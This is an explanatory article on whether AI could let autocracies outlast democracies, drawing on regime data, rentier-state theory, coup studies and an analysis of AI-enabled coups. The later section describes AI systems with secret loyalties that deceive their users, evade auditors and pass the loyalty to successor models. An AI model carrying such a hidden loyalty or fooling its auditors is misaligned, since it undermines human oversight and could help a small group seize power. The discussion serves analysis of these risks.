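# Could an AI-enabled dictatorship or oligarchy outlast democracy?

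## What it would mean for a dictatorship to outlast democracy

Artificial intelligence (AI) might allow a dictator, or a small ruling group, to hold power for longer than democracies survive. Every ruler so far has needed many other people to police, fight, administer and inform for him, and those people could desert him. Some writers think AI systems could take over enough of this work that desertion would no longer threaten the ruler. Others reply that dictatorships have faults no technology can repair, and that established democracies are harder to destroy than they look.

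In 1989 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that, after the defeat of fascism and communism, Western liberal democracy might become the universal form of government. People who think a dictatorship could outlast democracy reject that forecast, but they can reject it in several ways, and evidence for one may not support another.

### Kinds of regime

A democracy is a regime in which free, fair and recurring elections decide who governs. The most detailed attempt to measure democracy is V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a University of Gothenburg project that draws on the judgments of more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. In V-Dem's annual survey, *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) specify that elected officials must actually hold power, all adults must have the vote, parties must be able to form and compete, and speech, media and civil society must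 be free enough to give challengers a reasonable chance. A liberal democracy also has courts, a legislature and rights that constrain the executive. Denmark is a liberal democracy, while Ghana is an electoral democracy, meaning that it meets the electoral standard but not the liberal one.

An autocracy is any regime that is not a democracy. V-Dem divides autocracies by whether they hold multiparty elections for the chief executive. Electoral autocracies, such as Russia and Türkiye today, hold these elections, but they are not free or fair enough for the opposition to win on equal terms. Closed autocracies, such as China and Saudi Arabia, do not hold them. These are two of the four regime types that Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg proposed in 2018 in *Regimes of the World (RoW)*. They proposed the scheme because most governments now hold multiparty elections in law, but many of those elections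 are only for show, so holding a vote is weak evidence that a country is a democracy.

Nord and colleagues place 21 countries so close to the scheme's line between democracies and non-democracies that measurement error alone could put them on the wrong side. Any count of how often democracies end therefore depends somewhat on where that line is drawn.

V-Dem's categories describe how a government gets into office, while other terms describe who holds power inside an autocracy and how far that power reaches. In a dictatorship, one person or a very small group holds power without effective limits, as Kim Jong Un does in North Korea. In an oligarchy, the members of a small group share power and must keep one another in check. The Soviet Union after Stalin's death is a fair example. In 1964, senior Communist Party officials removed the party's leader, Nikita Khrushchev, which nobody could have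 done to Stalin. A totalitarian regime is a dictatorship that tries to control nearly all social and private life, as Nazi Germany did.

### Three meanings of "outlast"

In the most modest sense, an autocracy outlasts democracy if it survives longer than a typical democracy, as some already have. One-party rule in the Soviet Union lasted about seven decades, longer than many democracies have, but its longevity did not make the rest of the world any less free after 1991.

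A larger claim is that autocracies come to hold most of the world, which could happen even if no single regime lasts. In Iran, for example, the 1979 revolution replaced the shah's monarchy with another autocracy. On one reading the claim is already true, since Nord and colleagues count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74% of the world's people living under the autocracies. It is unclear whether that majority will last.

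The most extreme claim, made mainly by people who write about advanced AI, is that one autocracy becomes effectively permanent. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman discuss a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. A dictator could replace unreliable officials with such systems, but he could rely on the systems only if someone had solved the problem of alignment. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers or owners intend. Finnveden and his co-authors say that nobody has solved this problem yet, though they suspect that enough time and effort would.

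Lock-in is a state in which an important feature of society has become very unlikely to change for a very long time. *AGI and Lock-in* describes it in terms of prediction: the feature's long-run outcome is uncertain before some date, and only a few possibilities remain likely afterwards. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his earlier book *The Precipice*, defined it in terms of ability, as a condition in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. The two definitions can give different results for a dictatorship. Suppose a ruler could restore elections tomorrow by signing a decree, but he, his AI advisers and his chosen successors will all predictably refuse to. His regime is locked in under the predictive definition, but whether it is under Ord's depends on whether one counts an option that its holder will never take.

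Neither definition makes lock-in bad in itself, since a society could in principle lock in free elections. The worry about dictatorship is that AGI might let an institution preserve its aims without error and enforce them without human helpers. *AGI and Lock-in* discusses lock-in lasting millions of years. Historical regimes have been far shorter-lived. The Nazi regime, which promised a "Thousand-Year Reich", lasted 12 years.

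### The breakdown rate

The chance that a regime lasts a thousand years depends on its breakdown rate, the probability that a regime of its type ends in a given year. If this rate *r* is constant, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, and the average lifetime is 1/*r*.

A regime with a 2% chance of ending each year lasts 50 years on average. Half end within 35 years, and the average is higher because a few last much longer. The chance of reaching 1,000 years is about 2 in a billion. The figures below are illustrative and do not describe any actual type of regime.

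| Breakdown rate per year | Average lifetime | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | 13% | about 2 in a billion |
| 0.5% | 200 years | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.2% | 500 years | 82% | 14% |
| 0.07% | about 1,430 years | 93% | about 50% |

To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime thus needs an annual rate of collapse just below 0.07%, roughly a thirtieth of the rate in the top row. For a million years, the rate must be a thousand times lower still. A technology that made dictators ten times safer would be a historic change, but most of the regimes it protected would still fall within a millennium. So even if AI would help autocrats survive, their regimes would not be permanent unless it also came close to eliminating every cause of collapse at once.

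For comparison, Arbesman (2011) collected the lifetimes of 41 empires from between 3000 BCE and 600 CE and found that a constant rate of collapse described them reasonably well. The average empire lasted about 220 years, which implies a collapse rate of a little under 0.5% a year and roughly a one in a hundred chance of lasting a thousand years. Two more flexible curves fitted better, but he chose the constant rate partly for its simplicity. "Empire" is also a looser category than "regime", because an empire can keep its name through several forms of government.

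A dictatorship can last a long time without being nearly permanent. A regime with a 2% chance of breaking down each year has about a one in four chance of lasting 70 years. The Soviet Union's seven decades are therefore consistent with a 2% rate, and an observer in 1980 would have been wrong to take its long survival as proof that it was nearly permanent.

*Unraveling 20th-century political regime dynamics using the physics of diffusion* (Pirker-Díaz, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) gives reason to think that a dictatorship with decades ahead of it may look much the same from the outside as one that is about to collapse. The study uses 25 V-Dem measures of elections, association and expression from 1900 to 2021. It applies a method from physics that treats countries as drifting particles and measures how far they move in a given time. Full democracies, such as Norway since 1946, changed little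 and only gradually. Autocracies that used tightly controlled elections, such as communist Albania under its single party, also stayed the same for long periods, but when they changed, they changed quickly and by a large amount.

### Two rates, one outcome

A breakdown rate describes the prospects of a regime. To get from there to the state of the world takes two rates and a simple model. Suppose every country is either a democracy or an autocracy. Each year a fraction *d* of the democracies break down, and a fraction *a* of the autocracies democratise. If *D* is the share of countries that are democracies, the flow out of democracy is *D* × *d* and the flow into it is (1 − *D*) × *a*. The share stops changing when the two flows are equal, and solving for *D* gives

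*D* = *a* / (*a* + *d*).

Countries go on switching after that point, but the switches cancel out. The numbers here are again illustrative.

| Democracies that break down each year (*d*) | Autocracies that democratise each year (*a*) | Long-run share of democracies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 67% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 91% |
| any rate above zero | 0 | none |

Democracies last a century on average in both of the first two rows, but their share of the world's countries falls from two thirds to less than a tenth because autocracies last much longer in the second row, a thousand years on average. In the third row, autocracies last just as long, but democracies make up nine tenths of countries because they almost never break down. The first two meanings of "outlast" are equivalent in this model, since most countries are autocracies exactly when the average spell of autocracy is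 longer than the average spell of democracy.

In the bottom row, autocracies never democratise, so every democracy eventually becomes an autocracy, and the breakdown rate affects only how long this takes. At a rate of 1% a year, half of the democracies are gone in about 70 years; at 0.01%, it takes about 7,000. The same happens if only one kind of autocracy is permanent, as long as every other regime keeps some fixed chance, however small, of turning into it. *AGI and Lock-in* similarly argues that a society with a fixed yearly probability of entering a stable state should expect to end up in one eventually. Likewise, if democracies could bring their own breakdown rate to zero while autocracies still occasionally fell, every regime would eventually be a democracy. If both could become permanent, the outcome would depend largely on which did so sooner.

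*Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (Klimm, 2022) fitted a finer version of this model to the records of 195 countries from 1800 to 2018. The finer model has 21 states instead of two, one for each step on a scale from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). Klimm used the records to estimate the yearly chance of moving from any state to any other. Some moves are large, such as Guatemala's fall from +2 to −9 in 1898, when Manuel Estrada Cabrera established a dictatorship.

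In the long run, Klimm's model settles at about 46% full democracies, 28% autocracies and 26% partial democracies. Half of full democracies cross into the autocratic half of the scale within 244 years, while half of full autocracies cross into the democratic half within 69. If the next centuries resembled the last two, democracies would outlast autocracies, but without the complete victory that Fukuyama's thesis suggests. In the model, autocracies increase until 2063 before they decline, because many of today's partial democracies are more likely to become less democratic than more democratic.

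Klimm offers these figures as orders of magnitude, and there are good reasons to treat them as rough. He treats all countries and all years alike. He leaves out wealth, although Treisman finds in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy* that low incomes and young institutions account well for the recent deterioration of democracy. He also leaves out the influence of neighbouring countries, although European democracies fell in a cluster in the 1930s and communist governments did the same around 1989. Klimm also thinks that two centuries of rising incomes probably make democratisation look more likely than it is.

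The evidence conflicts on whether age matters. Klimm tested whether a country's earlier history improved the predictions and found that its current score was enough. Marten Scheffer and colleagues, in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), found that a state's risk of ending rises over its first 200 years and then levels off, which allows a few to persist for millennia. Their sample was 324 premodern states across five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), so the finding may reveal little about modern elections. If dictatorships did follow a similar pattern, a constant rate estimated from young ones would understate the risk that old ones end.

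The biggest limitation is that both rates come from a world without advanced AI, and the dispute is about whether AI would change them. It might well change both, so evidence about the durability of autocracies cannot settle the matter without evidence about the fragility of democracies. Suppose a study showed convincingly that digital surveillance halves the rate at which autocracies democratise. If the same tools also halved the rate at which democracies break down, say by exposing coup plots, the long-run share of democracies would stay the same and the world would only change more slowly. If they doubled the breakdown rate instead, a world that had been heading for two-thirds democracy would be heading for one third.

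## The view that unfree governments are not bound to fail

Klimm's records favour democracy over the last two centuries, and Fukuyama (1989) gave the best-known reason for expecting this to continue. In *Have We Reached the End of History?*, he argued that liberal democracy no longer had a serious rival as an idea. Fascism had attracted people while it seemed to be winning, and it lost them when Germany and Japan lost the war. Communism had failed economically, and the Soviet elite no longer believed in it. Fukuyama added that liberal democracy had won mainly as an idea and that its victory in the material world was still incomplete, though he expected it to come.

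Three years later, Fukuyama (1992), in *The End of History and the Last Man*, gave two mechanisms. The first is that states need technology to win wars and stay independent, so they have to modernise, which brings cities, mass education and eventually markets. Central planning could take a country to the industrial level of 1950s Europe, but it coped badly with economies built on information and innovation. Fukuyama conceded that this pressure makes countries capitalist without making them free. Bismarck's Germany and modern Singapore combined advanced capitalism with authoritarian rule, and the economies of such countries can sometimes grow faster than those of any democracy. His second mechanism, which he used to explain democracy, comes from the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, who held that people want others to recognise their worth. On this account, educated and prosperous people feel this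 desire more strongly, and only a democracy recognises all its citizens equally.

The popular version of Fukuyama's thesis is that free societies win because they are richer, stronger and more legitimate. Fukuyama (2006) was more cautious. He denied proposing a rigid determinism like Marx's, and spoke of underlying forces that should leave the world with more democracy than it began with.

China shows where the argument is weakest. In February 1989 Fukuyama predicted mounting pressure for political change there, partly because the children of the elite were studying in the West. Protests began within months, and the army crushed them around Tiananmen Square. A desire for recognition may explain why people demand democracy, but not why rulers give in. Fukuyama's critics think rulers gave in mostly when they needed the people demanding democracy, and that rulers could stop needing them.

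### Armies that needed ordinary men

For much of the Middle Ages, the most effective soldier in Europe was an armoured horseman, who needed years of training and a great deal of money. A ruler who kept a small landowning class happy could ignore almost everyone else. Guns later let rulers turn peasants into useful soldiers quickly. States that could call up most of their young men then had an advantage, but they had to give those men some reason to fight. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* sets out this account and suggests that when mass-produced drones and robots do the fighting, a state might no longer need to be popular to make weapons, and might be able to ignore mass protests.

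The dates fit this story badly. As a reader of the essay pointed out, longbows, pikes and guns had ended the horseman's dominance by about 1500, but most of Europe then spent another three centuries under kings. Conscription doesn't fit well either. Imperial Germany fought the First World War with millions of conscripts under a chancellor who answered to the Kaiser. Stalin put more than 30 million people in uniform during the Second World War, and the survivors came home to the same dictatorship. Democracies don't always need mass armies, either. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has remained a democracy, and women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 although armies weren't seeking them as soldiers.

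Another reader suggested that the kind of soldier matters more than the number. Untrained conscripts are interchangeable and easy to command, whereas the heavy infantry of ancient Athens were a large, skilled class who could organise and make demands. This version fits the case of Stalin's army better, but it also makes the effect of drones uncertain. If drone warfare depends on many skilled young operators, rulers will have to please them. If it depends on the most advanced AI models, rulers will have to please only tens or hundreds of industry leaders and the thousands of engineers who work for them.

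Even autocracies with conscript armies gave their soldiers something in return. Bismarck's Germany introduced health insurance and old-age pensions, and it let adult men vote for a parliament, although that parliament could not dismiss the government. A ruler who needs soldiers seems to have to give them something, but he can often give them welfare or national pride instead of power. So the rifleman thesis is probably right that mass armies strengthened ordinary men's bargaining position, but wrong if it means that such armies were necessary or sufficient for democracy.

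One critic of the essay argued that the hard part of holding territory is getting its people to accept the government, and that robots are no better at this than riflemen. A hostile population can sabotage mines, factories and the robots themselves. A defender replied that a government might need only the mines and factories, and could guard those with machines. Their disagreement was ultimately about whether the ruler would be willing to kill or expel the inhabitants, since a ruler who was willing would need legitimacy much less.

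### Economies that needed workers

In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) makes a similar argument about work. He argues that the masses in the twentieth century tried to turn their vital role in the economy into political power. Miners or railway workers could bring a country to a halt by striking. If AI does the work, a strike threatens nobody, and Harari thinks people will find irrelevance much harder to fight than exploitation.

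His own examples show a limit to the argument, since economic importance can help people bring down a ruler without giving them control over the next one. He says that people who were vital to the economy made the Russian, Chinese and Cuban revolutions, but all three produced dictatorships.

In his second argument, Harari describes democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data. A democracy spreads information and decisions among many people and institutions, while a dictatorship concentrates them in one place. With twentieth-century technology, nobody at the centre could process everything in time, and Harari thinks this is one reason the Soviet economy fell behind the American one. Machine learning, by contrast, improves with more data, so a government that forced a billion people to hand over their DNA and medical records could do better medical research than a country that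 respected privacy.

The medical example is plausible, but finding patterns in a large database is very different from deciding what a country should produce. One argument could also hold without the other. A dictatorship might become much better at planning and still depend on its workers, who would then keep their leverage.

The political scientist Ian Bremmer, in *Ian Bremmer expects the next wave of technological innovation to favour closed, consolidated political systems* (2025), starts from a J-shaped graph he drew two decades ago, which plots a country's stability against its openness. Consolidated autocracies and mature democracies are both stable, and countries in between are the least stable. At the time, the internet was spreading information and helping citizens to organise. Bremmer thinks that a later "data revolution" reversed this effect, because network effects and surveillance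 gave power to whoever held the largest datasets. He expects AI at first to make both very closed and very open societies more fragile. As control of the best models consolidates, the curve would then reverse, to the advantage of closed societies. In his view, only the success of decentralised, open-source models would prevent this.

As evidence, Bremmer points to the reversal of the Arab Spring, the muzzling of the press in Hungary and Turkey, and Xi Jinping's consolidation of power in China. The timing fits, but it is less clear that technology was the cause. Egypt's generals used soldiers to remove the elected government in 2013, and governments were taking over newspapers and courts long before anyone had large datasets. Bremmer may be right about where the technology is heading, but these reversals could have happened without it.

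In *The Super-Scary Theory of the 21st Century* (2023), the economist Noah Smith considers the possibility that social media makes protest easier everywhere, so only governments that can censor it will survive. If so, social media would make democracies fail more often and autocracies less often, which is the worst combination for the long-run share of democracies. Smith says he neither believes the theory nor fully disbelieves it. He notes that constant surveillance might leave a society listless and unproductive.

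### States that can live without taxpayers

In the most developed version of the argument, a government that lives on taxes wants its people to be productive, so it has reason to build schools, enforce contracts and keep the peace. It also needs their cooperation, because forcing everybody to pay is expensive. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced the growth of more responsive states to rulers' reliance on their citizens. They think this reliance may have done more than elections to keep governments responsive.

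Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a state that relies on income its citizens' work doesn't produce, usually from oil. Its ruler can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich without asking the public for money. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxing workers. If a quarter of them stop paying, it loses a fifth of its income and will probably have to negotiate. If workers supply only 10% of its revenue, the same revolt costs it 2.5%, a loss it may be able to ignore.

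Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI could leave every government with little to gain from educating or employing ordinary people. Once AI systems produce most of the economy's output, states would get most of their money from companies that make or use AI. Drago and Laine think this would be worse than relying on oil, because an oil state still needs people to staff its offices and army. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar result even if nobody tries to seize power. States would adopt AI because it is cheaper or because their rivals have it, and citizens would gradually lose influence while elections continued. Redistribution might not solve the problem, since people living on state payments would depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

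History offers some support for this view. In the mid-nineteenth century, Peru's government relied on income from guano, the bird droppings that European farmers bought as fertiliser. A discussion of *The Intelligence Curse* quotes the sociologist Miguel Centeno, who wrote that this income let the Peruvian state exist with almost no contact with the society beneath it. Chile's government took about half its revenue from nitrates and iodine in 1900, but resource income did not give one ruler control of the country. Chile's congress at the time was strong enough to bring down one cabinet after another.

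Statistical studies disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic. Because oil states differ from other states in many ways, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), instead followed individual countries over long periods. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on resources. In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that the effect should appear only after the 1970s, when many governments took the profits that foreign companies had previously kept. They found that oil did make autocracies less likely to democratise after that change. Their reply is plausible because the theory concerns the government's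 income, not the oil itself.

Norway is the usual counterexample. It gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, by Drago and Laine's figures, and has saved the proceeds in a public fund worth more than $300,000 per person. But it had been a stable, independent democracy for over 60 years before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. Together with Andersen and Ross's result, this suggests that oil money does more to keep autocracies in place than to bring democracies down. Even if democracies broke down no more often, they would become much less common. In the two-rate model, if 1% of democracies break down each year, cutting the share of autocracies that democratise each year from 2% to 1% lowers the long-run share of democracies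 from 67% to 50%.

Norway shows that a democracy can survive partial dependence on rents, but it is a weaker precedent for AI than it looks because Norwegians still work and pay tax, and oil supplies less than a third of the government's income. No country has tested what happens when citizens contribute almost nothing.

A state that doesn't need its people may still treat them well. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per head. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality was still 109. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use to keep governments interested in their citizens, is therefore wrong to list Oman among states where most people live in abject poverty. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers spend on welfare when they fear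 revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and drones could remove that fear. If so, the economic argument depends on the military one, because people whose taxes the ruler no longer needs could still get concessions as long as they could threaten the ruler.

AI profits may also be harder to collect than oil profits, because AI companies could move abroad or lose their business to a rival with better technology, while an oil field stays where it is. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models public-sector automation in the European Union, where governments tax labour more heavily than capital. In its main scenario, automation raises output by 12% but shifts income towards capital, and it puts extra strain on public finances in all but two member states. Governments could raise taxes on capital, but they would then have to bargain with its owners, who would be very powerful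 if a few companies supplied most of the state's revenue.

Workers might not notice at first that they were losing bargaining power, because their pay could rise. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialised economies, wages would rise as labour's share of income fell. The same paper warns that democracy could suffer if workers own little of the capital, and offers Norway's fund as an example of how to avoid this.

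### Venice and the stability of oligarchies

If a state came to depend on a few owners, it might become an oligarchy, and oligarchies can last. Venice was one for five centuries. Puga and Trefler, in *International Trade and Institutional Change* (2014), trace its politics to its trade. Long-distance trade at first enriched a broad group of merchants, who used their wealth to end the de facto hereditary rule of the doge, the city's head of state, in 1032 and to set up a parliament in 1172. A contract called the *colleganza* helped newcomers join them. An investor who stayed at home supplied the capital, a merchant with little money made the voyage, and the two shared the profit.

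Trade later made a small group of Venetian merchants extraordinarily rich. Over almost four decades from 1297, they made seats in parliament hereditary and kept outsiders away from the most profitable trade. Puga and Trefler document the change using the names of 8,103 members of parliament and their families' use of the *colleganza*, a contract for financing trading voyages. No revolution overthrew the oligarchy, which lasted until Napoleon conquered the city in 1797.

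Venice was probably stable mostly because its ruling families restrained one another. They chose each doge through alternating rounds of voting and drawing lots, which made the result hard to rig, and they surrounded him with councils whose members served short terms. When Doge Marino Faliero plotted to make himself a prince in 1355, the Council of Ten, which handled state security, sentenced him to death. The families also admitted outsiders when they had to, adding thirty new families in 1381 after a war with Genoa. The lagoon and the navy also helped by keeping foreign armies out.

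Little of Venice's system would help a dictator, because it worked by stopping any one man from becoming one. Venice also doesn't show that oligarchies are nearly permanent. At a breakdown rate of 0.5% a year, close to the average that Arbesman found for ancient empires, about one regime in twelve would last 500 years, and Venice is famous partly because it was one of the survivors.

### Whether the democracies were lucky

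A regime that is stable at home can still lose a war, as Venice did. Some writers think the democracies owe their present position largely to the wars they won. Azar Gat, in *The Return of Authoritarian Great Powers* (2007), argued that these victories depended a good deal on luck. The Soviet Union lost the Cold War because its economic system was inefficient, but Germany and Japan had capitalist economies that worked. Gat thinks they lost mainly because they were medium-sized countries fighting the much larger United States. China now combines capitalism with one-party rule and has the size that Germany and Japan lacked. With about four times America's population, it needs only a quarter of America's income per head to match its total output.

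Daniel Deudney and G. John Ikenberry replied in *The Myth of the Autocratic Revival* (2009) that capitalist autocracies are unlikely to stay autocratic. They argued that growth creates an educated middle class that wants a say in government, and that markets need secure property, which requires laws that bind the ruler. A complex economy also produces many conflicting interests, which in their view open politics can settle better than one party can. They also expected closed governments to suffer more from corruption and bad policy.

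China's income per head has more than tripled in dollar terms since they wrote, and the country is still a closed autocracy. This is evidence against their view, but it isn't decisive, because South Korea and Taiwan also grew for decades before democratising. Automation would most directly weaken their argument about the middle class, whose influence comes largely from having skills that employers need. It would weaken the argument about property less, as long as many separate people owned the AI systems. Automation would also change Gat's argument. If machines did most of the work, energy and computer chips would matter more than population, and an autocracy would not have to be as large as China to become a great power.

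### Whether democracy makes countries richer

Gat's argument assumes that democracy gives a country no decisive economic advantage. The most careful test of this assumption is *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019) by Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson, who followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Countries often democratise after a slump, so a recovery can look like a benefit of democracy. The researchers therefore compared countries with similar recent growth and allowed for each country's lasting characteristics. They also used regional waves of democratisation, such as the one in Eastern Europe around 1989, to isolate changes of regime that began with events elsewhere.

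Twenty-five years after democratising, countries had a GDP per head about 20% higher than they would otherwise have had. The wave test gave similar results, though upheaval in neighbouring countries can also affect an economy other than through democratisation. The effect is valuable but modest, about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. China's economy grew by more than 9% a year for three decades after 1978 without democracy. The study gives good reason to think that democracy helps the average country, but little reason to think that a particular autocracy must fall behind.

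The study's evidence suggests that democracy raised incomes through more investment, more schooling, economic reform, better public services such as health care, and less social unrest. If all labour were automated, schooling and health care would lose much of their economic value, because they raise output mainly by making workers more productive. People would still want both, but a government would no longer fall behind its rivals by neglecting them. Investment and reform should keep more of their value as long as private owners decide where to put their money, since those owners will still prefer countries where the government cannot seize it. A dictator who already owned the AI systems and factories would not need to reassure private investors.

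Even a fully automated economy would benefit from social peace, because angry people could damage its power lines and data centres. Democracies get some of that peace by giving the losers of an election another chance at the next one. A dictator would have to rely on fear or generosity, and AI might make both easier.

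## The view that AI could free rulers from needing other people

Whether rulers rely on fear or generosity, they need staff, such as police to make arrests and officials to hand out money. Even if citizens lost all their economic leverage, rulers would still have to keep these staff content, unless AI could replace them too.

### Why nobody rules alone

Selectorate theory is about how many people a ruler has to please. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, define the selectorate (*S*) as everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition (*W*) as the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. When two candidates compete for a presidency, *S* is the electorate and *W* is about half of those who vote. In a one-party state, *S* might be a million party members and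 *W* a thousand generals, officials and security chiefs.

A leader with $1 billion a year to spend on staying in power could give a thousand people $1 million each, but five million voters only $200 each. With that many voters, the leader would do better to spend the money on roads or courts that all of them can use. This is why the theory links large winning coalitions to better public policy.

Supporters are more loyal when *W* is small relative to *S*. A general who helps a challenger into office cannot be sure of keeping his place, because the new ruler can fill his coalition from anywhere in the selectorate. If the new ruler picks a thousand people at random from a million, the general has a 0.1% chance of a place. If he now receives $1 million, he would be swapping that certain sum for a gamble worth $1,000 on average, so the present ruler can pay him far less than $1 million and keep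 the difference. When *W* is half of *S*, a supporter has an even chance of a place under the next ruler and much less reason to stay loyal to the present one.

The evidence for the theory is weaker than its logic. Clarke and Stone argued in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008) that the statistical method used to support the theory left out relevant variables, so some of the benefits credited to large coalitions may come from other features of democracy. This criticism matters less here, because the question is what happens when a ruler needs almost nobody, and no government in the original data was in that position.

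In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Milan Svolik (2012) argues that every dictator has to control the masses and share power with the allies who help him do so. Allies have brought down far more dictators than the masses have. Svolik established how 303 authoritarian leaders lost power between 1946 and 2008 by means other than natural death or a constitutional procedure. Regime insiders removed 205 of them. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

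These figures leave out leaders who died in office or left according to the rules. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) report that about two thirds of all leadership changes in dictatorships broke official rules or conventions, so insiders probably account for a little under half of all changes. Palace coups also often replace the leader but keep the autocracy in place, as happened when Khrushchev was removed. If AI ended such coups, it would therefore prolong individual dictators' rule more than it would prolong their regimes.

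A few dictators have freed themselves from their allies' control without any AI. In Svolik's account, a ruler does this through a series of small grabs for power. His allies could stop each one by rebelling, but they may die if the rebellion fails, so they hesitate, and after several grabs they are too weak to try. Stalin rose this way from first among equals to unchallenged ruler. Svolik calls such men established autocrats. They tend to last, as Fidel Castro did for half a century in Cuba. Even so, an uprising brought down Muammar Gaddafi, an invasion brought down Saddam Hussein, and a stroke killed Stalin.

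Most dictators never get that far. They have to promise their allies a share of power, and no court can enforce the promise. Beatriz Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, argues that ruling parties and elections make these promises easier to believe. Boix and Svolik (2009) make a similar case for committees and parliaments, which reassure allies by making it harder for the dictator to cheat. A dictator who could replace his allies with machines would have little reason to tolerate these institutions.

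### How AI could replace accomplices

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a small group that relies on AI systems for work that once needed many human supporters. The most detailed account is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for the research organisation Forethought. They consider AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. Such AI was far beyond anything that existed when they wrote in April 2025, but they note that many researchers and industry leaders thought it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

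They describe three developments that would make coups easier, each of which suits a somewhat different plotter.

| Development | Who could use it | What the AI must be able to do | Where it must be in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI workforce openly loyal to one leader | Heads of state, military officials, heads of AI companies | Replace soldiers, officials or engineers | The army, the government or the company |
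| AI with a secret loyalty | Mainly heads of AI companies; possibly officials, senior employees or foreign states | Do most AI research itself and hide its loyalty from auditors | The army or the government |
| Exclusive access to the best AI | Heads of AI companies, heads of state, a few senior officials or officers | Surpass human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion or hacking | Only the project that built it |

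Open loyalty is dangerous because it can come about legally. Suppose a head of state buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. As commander-in-chief he has a respectable reason to insist that they obey him, and everyone is in a hurry. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which takes priority when the two conflict. He may have had no coup in mind when he bought them, but he later orders them to surround the legislature, and they obey.

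A secretly loyal system would be more like a spy, appearing to serve the ministry or army that used it while working for somebody else. Davidson and his co-authors worry most about the head of a leading AI company. In 2025 it would have been very hard for him to arrange this without his engineers noticing, and the deceptive systems that researchers had built as demonstrations were crude and easy to catch. But if AI systems did the engineering, he could give the order without another human hearing it. Each generation of systems could then pass the loyalty on to the next, and the army might eventually buy one. Detection methods will improve too, so it is uncertain whether auditors would catch these systems. The auditors would be at a serious disadvantage if the company's AI was much better than theirs.

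Exclusive access to the most advanced AI could matter even in a country that still relied on human soldiers. Only a few organisations can afford to develop such AI, and they use new models internally for months before the public gets them. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become enormous. A small group with such a lead might design weapons and build them in automated factories, where no workers would notice and report it. It might instead hack into military robots, whether another country's or its own. Or it might get much better political advice than its opponents, which would also help an elected leader who wanted to gradually weaken the checks on his power.

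None of this requires control of the whole army. Davidson and his co-authors point out that a few battalions were enough for some past coups, provided they could keep the other forces from intervening.

### When a plot needs fewer people

Suppose that a seizure of power needs 500 people, and that each independently has a 1% chance of refusing to take part or leaking the plan. The chance that none of them does is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. With 20 people, it is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Replacing the other 480 with machines would therefore seem to make an almost hopeless plot likely to succeed.

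The problem with this calculation is that it assumes people decide independently. Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and found that about half succeeded, which would be very surprising if every participant decided alone. (The count leaves out plots that leaked before they became attempts, so the true failure rate for plots is higher.) Singh argues that officers mostly try to end up on the winning side, so each does what he expects the others to do. Officers in Ghana told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they had joined.

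This makes refusals strongly correlated. For example, the 500 people might all listen to the same broadcast, which has a 1% chance of convincing them that the coup is failing. If it does, they all refuse; otherwise they all obey. Each person still has a 1% chance of refusing, but the chance that nobody refuses is now 99%, whether there are 500 people or 20. Real coups lie between independent and perfectly correlated refusals, so reducing the number of accomplices helps a plotter less than the first calculation suggests.

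Singh argues that a plotter's most urgent task is to persuade everyone that he has already won. The leaders of the 1991 coup in the Soviet Union had much more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. Danny Orbach recounts in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017) that Yeltsin's side spread the story that soldiers were deserting the plotters in great numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off the attack on parliament.

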